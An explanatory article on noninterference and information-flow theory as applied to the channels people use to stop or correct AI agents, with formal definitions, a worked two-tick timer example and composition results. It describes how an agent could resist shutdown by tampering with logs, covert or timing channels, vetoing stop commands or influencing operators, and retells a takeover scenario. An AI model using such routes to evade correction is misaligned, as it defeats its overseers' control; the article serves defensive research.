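# Noninterference guarantees for the channels used to correct or shut down AI systems

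## What a correction channel is and what it means to isolate one

A correction channel is the whole path by which people stop, redirect or retrain an AI system. It begins with what people can see of the system's behaviour, continues with a human decision, and ends with a mechanism that halts or changes the system. With an ordinary machine, the main worry is reliability, since a button can stick and a wire can break. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud account, adds another worry because it acts in the same environment as the channel that controls it. It may be able to delete a log, congest the network that carries a command, or sway the person who has to decide.

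Computer scientists call the property that would rule this out noninterference. It holds between two parties when one party's actions do not affect what the other observes or outputs (the next section gives the formal version). A noninterference guarantee for a correction channel would be a proof, under stated assumptions, that the protected parts of the channel behave the same whatever the agent does. Research on isolating programs from one another dates from the 1970s and has developed largely separately from the much newer research on why an agent might interfere with its own off-switch.

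### One agent, one operator, four parts

Suppose an AI agent maintains software for a company. It runs on rented servers, where it can read and write files, run programs and use the company's accounts with outside services. An operator on each shift is authorized to stop it.

The observation path consists of the dashboard the operator watches and its sources, which are logs of the agent's commands, records of its network traffic and perhaps a summary written by a second AI model. The human decision is the operator's judgment that something has gone wrong and is bad enough to act on. The command path carries that decision to the stopping mechanism through a click in a control program, a message across the management network and an instruction to the software that schedules jobs. The stopping mechanism kills the agent's processes, withdraws its credentials or cuts the power. Redirecting or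 retraining the agent uses the same earlier parts but ends in a different mechanism, such as a new set of instructions or a new training run.

The parts of a correction channel can fail separately, and the stopping mechanism is often the easiest to get right. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. Another of Hall's interviewees, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says the difficulty lies with the people, who may have to decide before they have all the information.

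A correction channel depends on a person deciding to use it, as an accident that involved no AI shows. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station, his shirt tightening around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked stop button and nobody pressed it. He died ten days later. Those riders could plainly see the evidence that the escalator should be stopped. Perez points out that an AI agent can make matters worse by corrupting the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it, in which case even a perfectly protected command path will transmit the wrong decision.

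The observation path also needs protection, but isolating it completely would defeat its purpose, because an operator whose screen looks the same whatever the agent does learns nothing about the agent. Full noninterference is a sensible goal for the command path and the stopping mechanism, but the observation path has to allow the agent some influence over what the operator sees. A later section discusses how to control that influence.

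### No influence and no gain

The statement "the agent gains nothing by influencing the channel" can be true either because the agent cannot influence the channel or because it can but would not benefit from doing so.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the same split when they ask whether an agent would use its decision to control some variable. The answer depends on whether the variable is useful to control and whether it is possible to control. They draw the situation as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. Applied to the data centre, the relevant part looks like this, where utility is the quantity that the agent maximises:

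decision → stop command → utility

The agent can have a control incentive over the stop command, meaning a reason to influence the command to increase its utility, only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the command to its utility. Removing either arrow removes the incentive. Engineers try to remove the arrow from the decision to the command by putting the command on a separate network or in separate hardware, so that nothing the agent does reaches it. Theorists of agent incentives try to remove the arrow from the command to the utility by redesigning the objective so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the command arrives.

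Removing the left arrow gives protection that doesn't depend on the agent's aims, so it holds even if the agent is badly trained or an outsider has hijacked it. But somebody has to find every route from the agent to the command, including routes that nobody built on purpose. Removing the right arrow lets those routes stay open, but the protection then depends on the agent itself. Training has to produce a system that maximises the objective in the diagram, and the diagram has to be correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships between the variables.

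Removing the gain also doesn't prevent accidents. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train agents that have no incentive to control some sensitive part of their surroundings, but warns that such an agent may still affect that part systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. The maintenance agent might delete the operator's logs while clearing old files to free disk space, even though it gains nothing by keeping the operator uninformed.

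Farquhar and colleagues explain the gap with a comparison from computer security. Some systems make a user type a code repository's name before deleting it. This guards against accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion, whereas a secret password guards against both. Their approach suits things that ordinary behaviour rarely damages but deliberate action easily could. Each correction channel needs a separate argument that it fits this description, and they call proving it an open challenge. Isolation and their approach can complement each other here, since isolation too weak to hold a determined agent may still prevent accidents.

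Proposals also differ on which kinds of influence are bad. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's formulation requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, and to try neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from this formulation but drops the ban on causing the press, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Strict noninterference forbids even an honest "I think I have broken something, please stop me", because it influences the operator's decision just as a lie would.

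### Integrity and confidentiality

The glossary entry *information security* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and includes authenticity under it. It defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. For the command path, integrity requires that the agent cannot alter, forge or suppress a command, which limits flow from the agent to the command. Confidentiality requires that the agent cannot learn that a command is coming, which limits flow in the opposite direction.

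A correction channel needs integrity above all, which means that the agent cannot affect the commands sent through it. An agent will still stop if it can only read the stop command, but not if it can change "stop" to "continue", however little else it knows.

Confidentiality matters when time passes between the decision to intervene and its effect. Even in a few seconds, an agent that learns of the decision could finish or conceal whatever the operator wanted to prevent. Over longer periods, an agent that can tell when people are preparing to intervene could behave well until they lose interest. But stopping a system without warning can also do harm. Perez notes that an abrupt halt in a process plant can cause the very release it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in ordered steps. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database is a milder case, and the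 agent can finish cleanly only if it is told to stop. Whether to hide the stop therefore depends on the system, but integrity is needed in every case.

NIST lists a third property, availability, meaning timely and reliable access to information. A stop command that arrives intact but an hour late may come too late to prevent harm. A proof of noninterference rules out such a delay only if its model of the system includes time, and many models do not.

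### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory of isolation began with confidentiality. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might do its job properly but also pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never find out. Lampson asked how a computer system could constrain such a program so that it could transmit information only to its caller.

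Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use anything the supervisor (the core of the operating system) maintains that the confined program can write and an outsider can read, such as the contents of a permanent file or even whether a file is in use. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce anyway. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which the service's owner must receive and which can hide a few bits or tens of bits of information even when its form is tightly restricted. Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are things that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the machine's load, which a second program can detect as a change in performance.

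One remedy is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson judged this sufficient but quite impractical, since even innocuous requests to the supervisor can leak information. A more workable rule lets the confined program call only programs that are trusted or also confined. For leaks through bills and machine load, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines in advance what goes into the channel and the supervisor makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk activity. Where masking is too inefficient, the designer can settle for limiting how fast information leaks.

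All of this assumes a complete list of channels. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Later work has done better than he expected for some kinds of channel, but the difficulty remains.

The same problem arises in correction, with the agent in place of the untrusted program and the command path in place of the program's owner. If no information can pass from the agent to the command path, the agent cannot alter a command, so protecting the command's integrity amounts to confining the agent. All three of Lampson's kinds of channel exist in the data centre. The agent and the control software may share a disk that the agent can fill, the agent writes reports to the operator, and the agent's workload can slow the servers that run the control software.

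Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels is to dictate their contents in advance, as a customer can do with a bill without losing anything. This remedy is not available for the observation path, because an operator would have no use for agent reports that the operator had dictated in advance.

### Storage, timing, covert and side channels

The term "covert channel" has broadened since 1973 and now usually includes storage channels. Security researchers also separate how a signal travels from whether the sender intends to send it.

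A storage channel is an unintended path for information through state that one party can change and another can read. For example, the next driver of a shared car can learn something about the last one from the position of the seat. A timing channel instead carries information through how long things take. When the lift in a block of flats is slow to arrive, the person waiting learns that a neighbour is using it. The usual test, given in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), is whether exploiting the channel requires measuring the timing of events. The paper adds that researchers consider storage channels the easier problem. However, *A Taxonomy for Attack Patterns on Information Flows in Component-Based Operating Systems* (2014) cites an argument by Wray that storage and timing are attributes of a channel, and that one channel may have both.

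The other distinction is whether the sender intends to pass on information. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reserves "covert channel", in its narrow sense, for collusion between a sender and a receiver. A bridge player who hesitates before bidding to signal a strong hand to a partner is using a covert channel that is also a timing channel. In a side channel, the sender is an unwitting victim whose normal activity reveals information, as when a burglar sees newspapers piling up on a doorstep and infers that the family is on holiday.

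When the agent tries to learn of a coming stop, the people and machines preparing it are unwitting senders, and the leak is a side channel. When the agent tries to influence the command path, it is a deliberate sender, but nothing on that path is colluding with it to decode signals hidden in its delays. Many channels that would break a secrecy guarantee may therefore leave a stop command unaffected. The dangerous channels are those that change whether the command arrives, what it contains or when it takes effect.

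Keeping a pending stop secret requires stricter limits on leaks than computer security has traditionally used. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US government's "Orange Book" of computer security criteria, treats a leak of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It treats less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Those limits make sense for documents, but "a stop is coming" is a single bit, which a channel at the acceptable limit could leak in about a second.

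### From theory to requirement

For most of history, machines did not resist being stopped, and Perez observes that the law has always relied on this. When Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, it was managers and engineers who had devised the scheme. That assumption has become hard to maintain. OpenAI reported that its models circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet during a security evaluation in July 2026. US legislators have started to respond with a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which Hall reported was still in committee in September. Perez surveyed forty existing AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

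The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a document on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including leading AI developers and government safety institutes. Its companion report on AI agents lists interruptibility as one of ten principles. Under this principle, human operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanisms that let them do this. The report recommends building those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system.

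Read literally, "unable to tamper" requires that an agent have no influence over its correction channel. An agent that could disable its off-switch would fail this requirement even if it had no reason to disable it. The practices listed under the principle, such as operating-system rules that forbid an agent to disable the controls for ending it, are design choices and don't prove that the agent is unable to tamper. The companion report also covers only agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It excludes agents that work exactly as their engineers built them and effectively pursue misaligned goals, although these are the agents most likely to try to tamper.

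## Noninterference: the formal property and how it is proved

Proving that an agent cannot tamper with its off-switch requires an exact definition of "cannot tamper". Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined noninterference for computer systems in general in *Security Policies and Security Models*, and most later work starts from their definition. Military secrecy was among their main examples, but they noted that the approach also suits systems that are partly or even entirely manual.

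### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer describe a system as a state machine, which is always in one definite state and moves to another when a user gives a command. The definition uses these symbols:

- U is the set of users, who may be people or programs.
- S is the set of states, and s₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- C is the set of commands.
- do(s, u, c) is the state that follows when user u gives command c in state s.
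- out(s, u) is the output that user u receives in state s, such as the contents of a screen.

A run w is a list of pairs (u, c) that records who gave which command, in order. Write ⟦w⟧ for the state the machine reaches after w. If G is a group of users, then purge(w, G) is the run that remains after crossing out every command from a member of G and keeping the rest in order. The group G does not interfere with another group G′ if

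out(⟦w⟧, u) = out(⟦purge(w, G)⟧, u) for every run w and every user u in G′.

The left side is what u sees after the full run. The right side is what u would have seen if the members of G had done nothing. The definition is strong mainly because it applies to "every run", so a single run in which the two sides differ, however long or contrived, violates the property.

For secrecy, G is the group that handles secrets and G′ is everybody who must not learn them. For the integrity of a stop command, G is the agent and G′ is the switch that stops it:

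out(⟦w⟧, switch) = out(⟦purge(w, agent)⟧, switch) for every run w.

The output to the switch is the stop command, so the formula requires the switch to receive the same command whether or not the agent has acted. *Information Integrity Policies*, by Li, Mao and Zdancewic, makes the same substitution in general form, replacing "secret" in the secrecy version with "tainted" and "public" with "untainted". Purging the operator's commands and comparing the agent's outputs would instead require that a pending stop remain secret from the agent. That requirement can hold only until the stop takes effect, since a stop that works has to affect the agent.

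A more specific version of the definition removes only certain commands by certain users. Goguen and Meseguer use it for a "security officer", the only person whose commands can change the table of permissions. A rule that only the operator on duty may issue a stop has the same form.

### A switch with a two-tick timer

An example machine has three users: an agent, an operator and a switch. The agent can send messages to a mailbox. The operator can press a stop button, which starts a countdown of two ticks so that the agent has time to save its work. The switch has a clock, and each tick lowers a running countdown by one. When the countdown reaches zero, the output to the switch changes from "hold" to "cut", and the switch cuts the power.

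The state is the number of messages in the mailbox and the timer's value, which is off, 2, 1 or 0. The table shows one run with the agent's message and the same run after the purge.

| Command | Mailbox, timer | Output to switch | Mailbox, timer after purge | Output to switch after purge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, off | hold | 0, off | hold |
| operator: press | 0, 2 | hold | 0, 2 | hold |
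| switch: tick | 0, 1 | hold | 0, 1 | hold |
| agent: send | 1, 1 | hold | (no command) | (no command) |
| switch: tick | 1, 0 | **cut** | 0, 0 | **cut** |

The mailboxes differ at the end, but that doesn't matter because the switch never receives anything about the mailbox. Both runs end in "cut".

Suppose an engineer worries that two ticks are too few to save a large file, and so lets any message from the agent reset a running countdown to 2. The same pair of runs then gives a different result.

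| Command | Mailbox, timer | Output to switch | Mailbox, timer after purge | Output to switch after purge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, off | hold | 0, off | hold |
| operator: press | 0, 2 | hold | 0, 2 | hold |
| switch: tick | 0, 1 | hold | 0, 1 | hold |
| agent: send | 1, 2 | hold | (no command) | (no command) |
| switch: tick | 1, 1 | **hold** | 0, 0 | **cut** |

This pair breaks noninterference. An agent that sends a message after every tick never stops, even if it doesn't intend this. A program that regularly reports its progress would have the same effect.

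A tester could easily have missed the fault. If the agent sends its message immediately after the press, the timer is still at 2, so restarting it changes nothing and the faulty machine cuts the power on time. The definition covers all runs because the fault shows up in only some of them.

The purge does not remove the operator's commands, so the first machine satisfies the definition even if the agent's messages persuade the operator never to press the button. Neither that run nor its purged version contains a press that could be delayed. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users may get information outside the system but did not try to describe it. They also set aside user authentication. If an agent obtained the operator's password, it could issue commands under the operator's name, and the purge would not remove them.

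If the machine includes the operator as a component that reads the mailbox and decides whether to press the switch, the agent can affect the switch through the operator. Noninterference then fails for any operator who takes the agent's messages into account. Intransitive noninterference is a variant for such cases that allows influence only through named intermediaries.

### Checking steps instead of runs

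Even this small machine has infinitely many runs, so nobody can establish the property by going through them. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a proof method that looks only at single steps. It is a version of a theorem that Goguen and Meseguer published after their first paper. The person doing the proof first decides which states look the same to the protected party. For the switch, let two states look the same when their timers have the same value, whatever is in the mailbox. Three unwinding conditions then have to hold:

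- *Output consistency*: if two states look the same to the switch, the switch receives the same output in both.
- *Step consistency*: if two states look the same to the switch and the same command occurs in both, the two resulting states also look the same to it.
- *Local respect*: a command from the agent never changes how the state looks to the switch.

The original machine meets all three conditions. Output consistency holds because the output depends only on the timer. Step consistency holds because the timer's new value after any action depends only on its old value. A press sets the timer to 2 if it is off and otherwise does nothing, a tick lowers a running timer by one, and a message does not change it. Local respect holds because messages change only the mailbox.

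In the faulty machine, output consistency and step consistency still hold, because the new timer value is still a function of the old one. Local respect fails because a message that arrives when the timer is at 1 moves it to 2, and those two states are distinguishable to the switch. Checking one command in one state is enough to find this failure, without searching through runs, and it identifies the line of the design that needs repair.

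Comparing a full run with its purged version step by step shows why the three conditions are enough. Both start in s₀, so their states initially look the same to the switch. A command from the operator or the switch occurs in both runs, and step consistency keeps the two states looking the same. A command from the agent occurs only in the full run, but by local respect it doesn't change how the state looks to the switch. The final states therefore also look the same to the switch, and by output consistency the outputs are equal. Rushby's proof is this argument written as an induction on the length of the run.

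The hard part of the proof is choosing which states to treat as alike. If states counted as alike whenever their current outputs matched, step consistency would fail even for the good machine, because timers at 2 and 1 both give "hold", but one tick later the first still gives "hold" and the second gives "cut". If the comparison included the mailbox, local respect would fail. Rushby shows that a suitable choice exists for every secure system, which is to treat two states as alike if no sequence of later commands could make the protected party's outputs differ. A failed proof attempt may therefore mean that the system is insecure, or only that the prover chose the wrong definition of alike. The most thorough proof of this general kind for a real operating-system kernel is the one for seL4, discussed in its own section below.

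Rushby also uses the theorem to work out when a table of read and write permissions is enough to guarantee noninterference. Some of the conditions apply to the mechanism that enforces the table. For instance, a command may change only what its user has permission to write, and the new value may depend only on what that user has permission to read. The other conditions apply to the table itself. If one party can write something that another can read, the policy must allow the first to influence the second. If the policy allows one party to influence another, the second must be able to read everything the first can read.

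These rules conflict when applied to a correction channel. The operator may influence the switch, so the switch must be able to read whatever the operator reads, including the agent's messages. But the agent writes those messages, so the policy would have to let the agent influence the switch. Rushby's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the small machine is secure despite failing them. Still, a permission table alone is not enough to certify a channel in which the operator reads what the agent writes, and someone must also examine what each command does with the data it reads.

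All of these proofs concern a model. Goguen and Meseguer split the work into finding out what a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system and verifying the model, and described only the last step as purely mathematical. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* list assumptions that the 1982 model leaves implicit, including that information enters only through commands and that users learn things only through outputs. Like many models, the two-tick machine also leaves out real time, because its ticks are commands and the model does not represent how late they occur.

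### Why one run is not enough

Many safety requirements apply to each run of a system separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single log showing a file read followed by a network write proves a violation. They call such a requirement a trace property, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run.

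Noninterference is different, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. The faulty machine's log records press, tick, message, tick, with "hold" throughout. A machine that ignores the agent completely but starts its countdown at 3 would produce the same commands and outputs. The log therefore reflects interference in the faulty machine but not in the other. Telling the two machines apart requires the run without the message, which is not in the log.

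Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this wider kind hyperproperties. Formally, a trace property is a set of acceptable traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented as a set of traces. "The mean response time over all executions is less than one second" is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow execution is acceptable depends on the others.

A successful shutdown drill, however carefully recorded, cannot establish that the agent has no influence over its switch, but a second run can show that it does. If the switch is deterministic, a tester can record a run, delete the agent's commands and replay the rest without running the agent again. Any difference in what the switch receives proves interference. If the switch receives the same input both times, the test has found no interference for that pair of runs, but other runs could still differ.

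Verifiers make this comparison using self-composition, in which they join two copies of a system into one larger system and check an ordinary trace property of the pair. For the switch, both copies would receive the same presses and ticks, only one would receive the agent's messages, and the property would be that the two outputs always agree. Clarkson and Schneider prove that such a reduction works for every hyperproperty whose violations can always be shown with some fixed number of finite runs. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extend self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, using a logic in which engineers already specify and check designs.

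### Secure parts, insecure whole

A correction channel consists of many components, often from different suppliers. Proving that each component is secure does not prove that the whole channel is secure.

An example in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) shows how. A process called Hughie reads a secret one bit at a time, and two other processes, Louie and Dewey, are not allowed to learn it. Louie and Dewey each try to send Hughie two messages through their own one-message buffer, then write a digit to a public output. Louie always writes 0, and Dewey always writes 1. Each of the three processes is secure on its own, since Hughie has no outputs and the other two have no inputs.

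When Hughie, Dewey and Louie are connected, a sender has to wait if its buffer is full. If the secret bit is 0, Hughie takes a message from Louie's buffer, which makes room for Louie's second message, and Louie then writes 0 while Dewey is still waiting. If the secret bit is 1, Hughie empties Dewey's buffer instead, and Dewey writes 1. The public output is therefore a copy of the secret, even though Hughie has sent no messages, because emptying a buffer releases the sender waiting to fill it.

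The same example applies to integrity if we replace the secret with an untrusted input and the public output with a trusted line. If the agent is in Hughie's position, it can stall a control program that waits for the agent to accept one message before doing anything else, even though the agent has no permission to write to any part of that program.

McCullough (1988) examined this question early on in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, and McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed restrictiveness, a property that does still hold when systems that have it are connected. Later work showed that much of the difficulty comes from feedback, where the output of one component returns to it through another. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and gave a separate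 method for systems with feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, similarly found that a family of related properties generally holds when systems run side by side or feed one another in a line, but not when they form a loop. A stricter property that McLean calls separability, which is close to complete isolation in both directions, holds even with loops.

Correction forms a loop in which the agent affects the dashboard, the operator reads the dashboard and controls the switch, and the switch affects the agent. The favourable results for systems connected in a line therefore do not cover the whole channel, and requiring separability would forbid the connections that make the channel useful. A designer has to either prove noninterference for the assembled system or use components with a property that still holds under feedback.

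Practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce progress-insensitive noninterference, which doesn't cover leaks through whether a program keeps going or gets stuck. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two systems with this property can form an insecure system when they run in parallel. The property has a more direct weakness for a stop command, because an agent that can make the control program hang can block the command without altering anything the program outputs.

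### Filling in the details of a design

Engineers often start with a design that leaves some choices open and settle them later. Computer scientists call this refinement if the finished system behaves only in ways the design allowed. Refinement preserves trace properties, because if no run the design permits violates a rule, no run in the finished system does either. It does not always preserve noninterference, so a design with open choices can satisfy noninterference while the finished system violates it.

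Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so an observer cannot infer it. If a programmer makes the system always output the secret, it still follows the design but is no longer secure. McLean likewise points out that removing possible outputs can turn a channel that carried no information into one that carries some.

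A timer can go wrong in this way too. Suppose the design allows the switch to cut the power after one or two ticks. A programmer makes it wait one tick if the mailbox is empty and two if it has a message. Every run fits the design, but the agent can now choose the delay through the mailbox.

Goguen and Meseguer's original definition applies to deterministic machines, so the problem arises only when people extend it to designs that leave some behavior open. Clarkson and Schneider identify the hyperproperties that refinement always preserves. One of them is observational determinism, which requires a system to behave deterministically as far as the protected observer can tell. For the switch, that means specifying the delay in the design, or at least what it may depend on, before anyone writes the code.

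### A switch that never fires

A proof of noninterference does not prove that a stop works. For example, a switch that always receives "hold" satisfies noninterference because its output is the same in every run, with or without the agent's commands.

Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction for software in general, between noninterference and program correctness. Noninterference restricts where data can come from, while correctness requires the right output for each input, and neither guarantees the other. They consider noninterference alone weaker than the integrity people need in practice.

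The missing requirement for the stop button is that pressing it cuts the power. Clarkson and Schneider's version of this requirement, guaranteed service, says that every request must eventually receive a response. "Eventually" is too weak for an emergency, and no finite log can refute it, because the response might still come later. A deadline such as "the power is off by the second tick after a press" is more useful and easier to check, since one late run disproves it.

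A deadline can hold without noninterference. If the faulty machine were changed so that only the agent's first message after a press restarted the countdown, the agent could still interfere by postponing the cut by a tick, but the power would always go off within three ticks. Many engineers would reasonably prefer this machine to one that gives the agent no influence over the timing, because it allows time to save a large file and still has a firm limit. If the only concern is that the agent stops in time, the proof needs to show that the deadline holds in every run, whatever sequence of commands the agent sends.

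Noninterference lets engineers apply test results to untested conditions. If it holds, the switch receives after any run exactly what it would have received with the agent absent. Engineers can then test the button on an idle system and know that the result applies with any agent attached, including one far more capable than any they could use in a test. Without noninterference, they would have to test the button again with each new agent. Noninterference also rules out stops that the agent triggers itself.

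McLean mentions a version of the property for availability, in which one party's behaviour cannot slow down the other party's service. This is closer to what a stop command requires, but it still permits a service that is slow for everyone.

### Measuring partial influence

Noninterference is all or nothing, and real systems rarely achieve it completely. Information theory can measure the remaining interference as channel capacity. This is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit with an arbitrarily small chance of error, and a channel with zero capacity transmits nothing.

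Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, adapt such measures to integrity. Their term for how much untrusted information reaches a trusted output is contamination. Formally it is the conditional mutual information

C = I(U_in ; T_out | T_in),

where U_in is the untrusted input, T_in the trusted input and T_out the trusted output. It measures how much somebody who already knows the trusted input learns about the untrusted input by looking at the trusted output. In their example, each input is a single random bit, and the output is 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Anyone who knows the trusted bit and the output can work out the untrusted bit, so the contamination is one bit.

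They define a second measure, suppression, for how much of a trusted message is lost on the way. Contamination and suppression can each occur without the other. A program that outputs the trusted message with untrusted text attached contaminates it, but a reader can still recover the whole message. A program that scrambles the message with random noise suppresses it without contaminating it, because no untrusted input is involved. Contamination is the mirror image of a leak of secrets, but suppression has no counterpart in secrecy. The distinction matters for a stop command, where the main danger is that the message gets lost.

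An attacker who learns 10 bits of a random 256-bit key still has 2²⁴⁶ possibilities to try, but one bit of influence over a stop command at a critical moment is enough to control whether the system stops.

Average contamination can also be very low even when the agent can cancel every stop command. Suppose an operator's line carries "continue" in 999 hours out of 1,000 and "stop" in the remaining one, and the agent has a veto that turns "stop" into "continue". The veto contributes no contamination in the "continue" hours, because it doesn't change the output, and at most one bit in the "stop" hour. The average is therefore at most 0.001 bits an hour, less than a three-millionth of the Orange Book's limit of one bit per second.

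If the agent always uses its veto, measured contamination falls to zero, because an input that never varies carries no information. The veto also destroys all the information in the message. Suppression measures this loss, but it averages only about 0.011 bits an hour because the message is almost always "continue".

Measuring the worst case over the commands the operator might send, rather than the average, solves part of the problem. When the operator has sent "stop", the agent's veto has a capacity of one bit, the maximum. But a worst-case capacity can still mislead. If the agent could make a stop fail only one time in a hundred, the capacity of its influence would be about 0.005 bits per stop, which would look negligible in an assessment of secrecy. Whether a 1% chance of failure is acceptable depends on what the stop is meant to prevent. For a stop command, it is more informative to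 state the highest probability of failure the agent can cause and the longest delay it can add.

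## The flows correction cannot do without: observation, judgement and feedback

The noninterference proofs for the stop button took the operator's presses as given. But an operator presses the button because of something the agent did, so some influence from agent to command is what the correction channel is for. The conflict with noninterference follows in four steps:

1. A correction is useful only if people are more likely to issue it when the agent has done something that calls for it.
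2. The command must therefore differ between some runs in which the agent behaves differently and everything else is the same.
3. If the agent's actions make that difference, the agent interferes with the command.
4. Full noninterference between agent and command therefore rules out useful correction.

Let c(a, e) be the command that results when the agent does a and the rest of the world supplies e. Noninterference requires c(a, e) = c(∅, e) for every a and e, where ∅ means that the agent does nothing, so c(a, e) = c(a′, e) for any two courses of action a and a′. For the same e, the command must therefore be the same whether the agent repairs a database or deletes it, but useful correction needs "continue" for the repair and "stop" for the deletion.

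Suppose the maintenance agent goes badly wrong on one day in a hundred, and the company chooses which days to stop it without regard to what it is doing. The company then stops the agent on the same proportion of good days as bad ones. To catch nine bad days in ten, it would also have to stop the agent on nine good days in ten.

The first premise is the weakest, because some stops are useful even though they don't depend on what the agent has done. A permission that expires every midnight limits how long any fault can last. Engineers can also halt an agent because of a defect they found in its code before it ran. Both kinds of stop are compatible with noninterference, but neither will catch a fault that appears only in the agent's current work. The argument therefore applies to correction that responds to the agent's conduct, which is most of what people want from correction.

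### Isolating only the path after the decision

An engineer could reply that noninterference need only hold from the moment of decision onward, as it did in the machine with the two-tick timer. This is right as advice about where to enforce it.

The guarantee then covers little. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI system manages a large company. The system also manages the automated tools that the owners come to rely on to understand the company's affairs. Reported results improve for some time. Then the system takes direct control of the company's assets and ignores the owners' commands, including the command to shut down. With an isolated command path, the owners could still shut the system down at that point if they sent the command, but the path would not help during the earlier period, when they had no reason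 to send one.

In the human oversight framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an overseer's capacity to intervene depends on having enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to carry the action out. Isolating the path from the overseer's decision to the AI system protects that control but not the understanding.

It is also hard to say where the operator's decision begins. A program that filters the operator's alerts has already made part of it, and so has the manager who set the alert threshold last month. If the noninterference guarantee starts only when the operator clicks, it leaves both the filtering and the threshold open to the agent's influence.

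### Influence only through named intermediaries

Security researchers had met a similar problem in encryption. Rushby describes a controller that receives readable messages on its "Red" side and sends them to a network from its "Black" side. The body of each message goes through an encryption device. The header goes through a separate bypass, because it has to stay readable for the network to route the message. Red influences Black, but it must do so only through the encryption device or the bypass.

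Intransitive noninterference expresses this kind of requirement. A policy is a set of arrows showing who may directly influence whom. In traditional secrecy policies the arrows are transitive, so if A may influence B and B may influence C, then A may influence C directly. An intransitive policy drops that inference. For the maintenance agent it might be

agent → monitor → operator → switch

where the monitor is software that turns raw logs into alerts.

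The ordinary purge gives the wrong answer here. To test the switch, it removes the actions of every party with no direct arrow to the switch, here the agent and the monitor. Suppose the agent deletes a database, the monitor raises an alert, and the operator acts on whatever the screen shows. The switch receives "cut". After the purge, only the operator's action is left, the screen is empty, and the switch receives "hold". The two results differ, so the definition rejects a system that does only what the policy permits. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) shows the same failure in a system with three parties.

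J. Thomas Haigh and William Young repaired the definition by changing what the purge removes. An action now stays in the run if later actions could have carried its effect along the arrows to the protected party. Working backwards from the end of each run gives these results for the switch:

| Order of events | What the new purge keeps |
|---|---|
| agent acts, monitor reports, operator decides | all three |
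| agent acts, operator decides, monitor reports | operator decides |
| monitor reports, agent acts, operator decides | monitor reports, operator decides |
| agent acts, monitor reports | nothing |

The switch must receive the same output after the full run as after the part the purge keeps. In the second row, the operator decided before the monitor reported, so the agent's action must not affect the switch. If it does, the agent has some other route to the switch, perhaps a shared disk.

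The definition took several attempts. Goguen and Meseguer proposed a treatment in their original paper that they later recognised was incorrect. Another approach was to remove the intended channels from a design and prove that the remaining parts were isolated, but this was also subtly flawed. Rushby calls Haigh and Young's treatment the first really satisfactory one, but argues that their theorem for checking single steps is wrong and replaces it with a version whose proof a computer has checked.

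Ron van der Meyden identified a gap in Haigh and Young's definition too. Suppose two agents each have their own monitor, and both monitors report to one operator. Neither monitor sees the other's agent, so neither can know which agent acted first. Eggert and colleagues describe a system with this structure in which the operator's counterpart learns the order anyway. The system satisfies the definition because Haigh and Young's purge keeps the relevant actions in their original order. Yet the information about order arrives by a route that neither monitor controls, and the monitors could not have supplied it even by pooling everything the policy lets them know.

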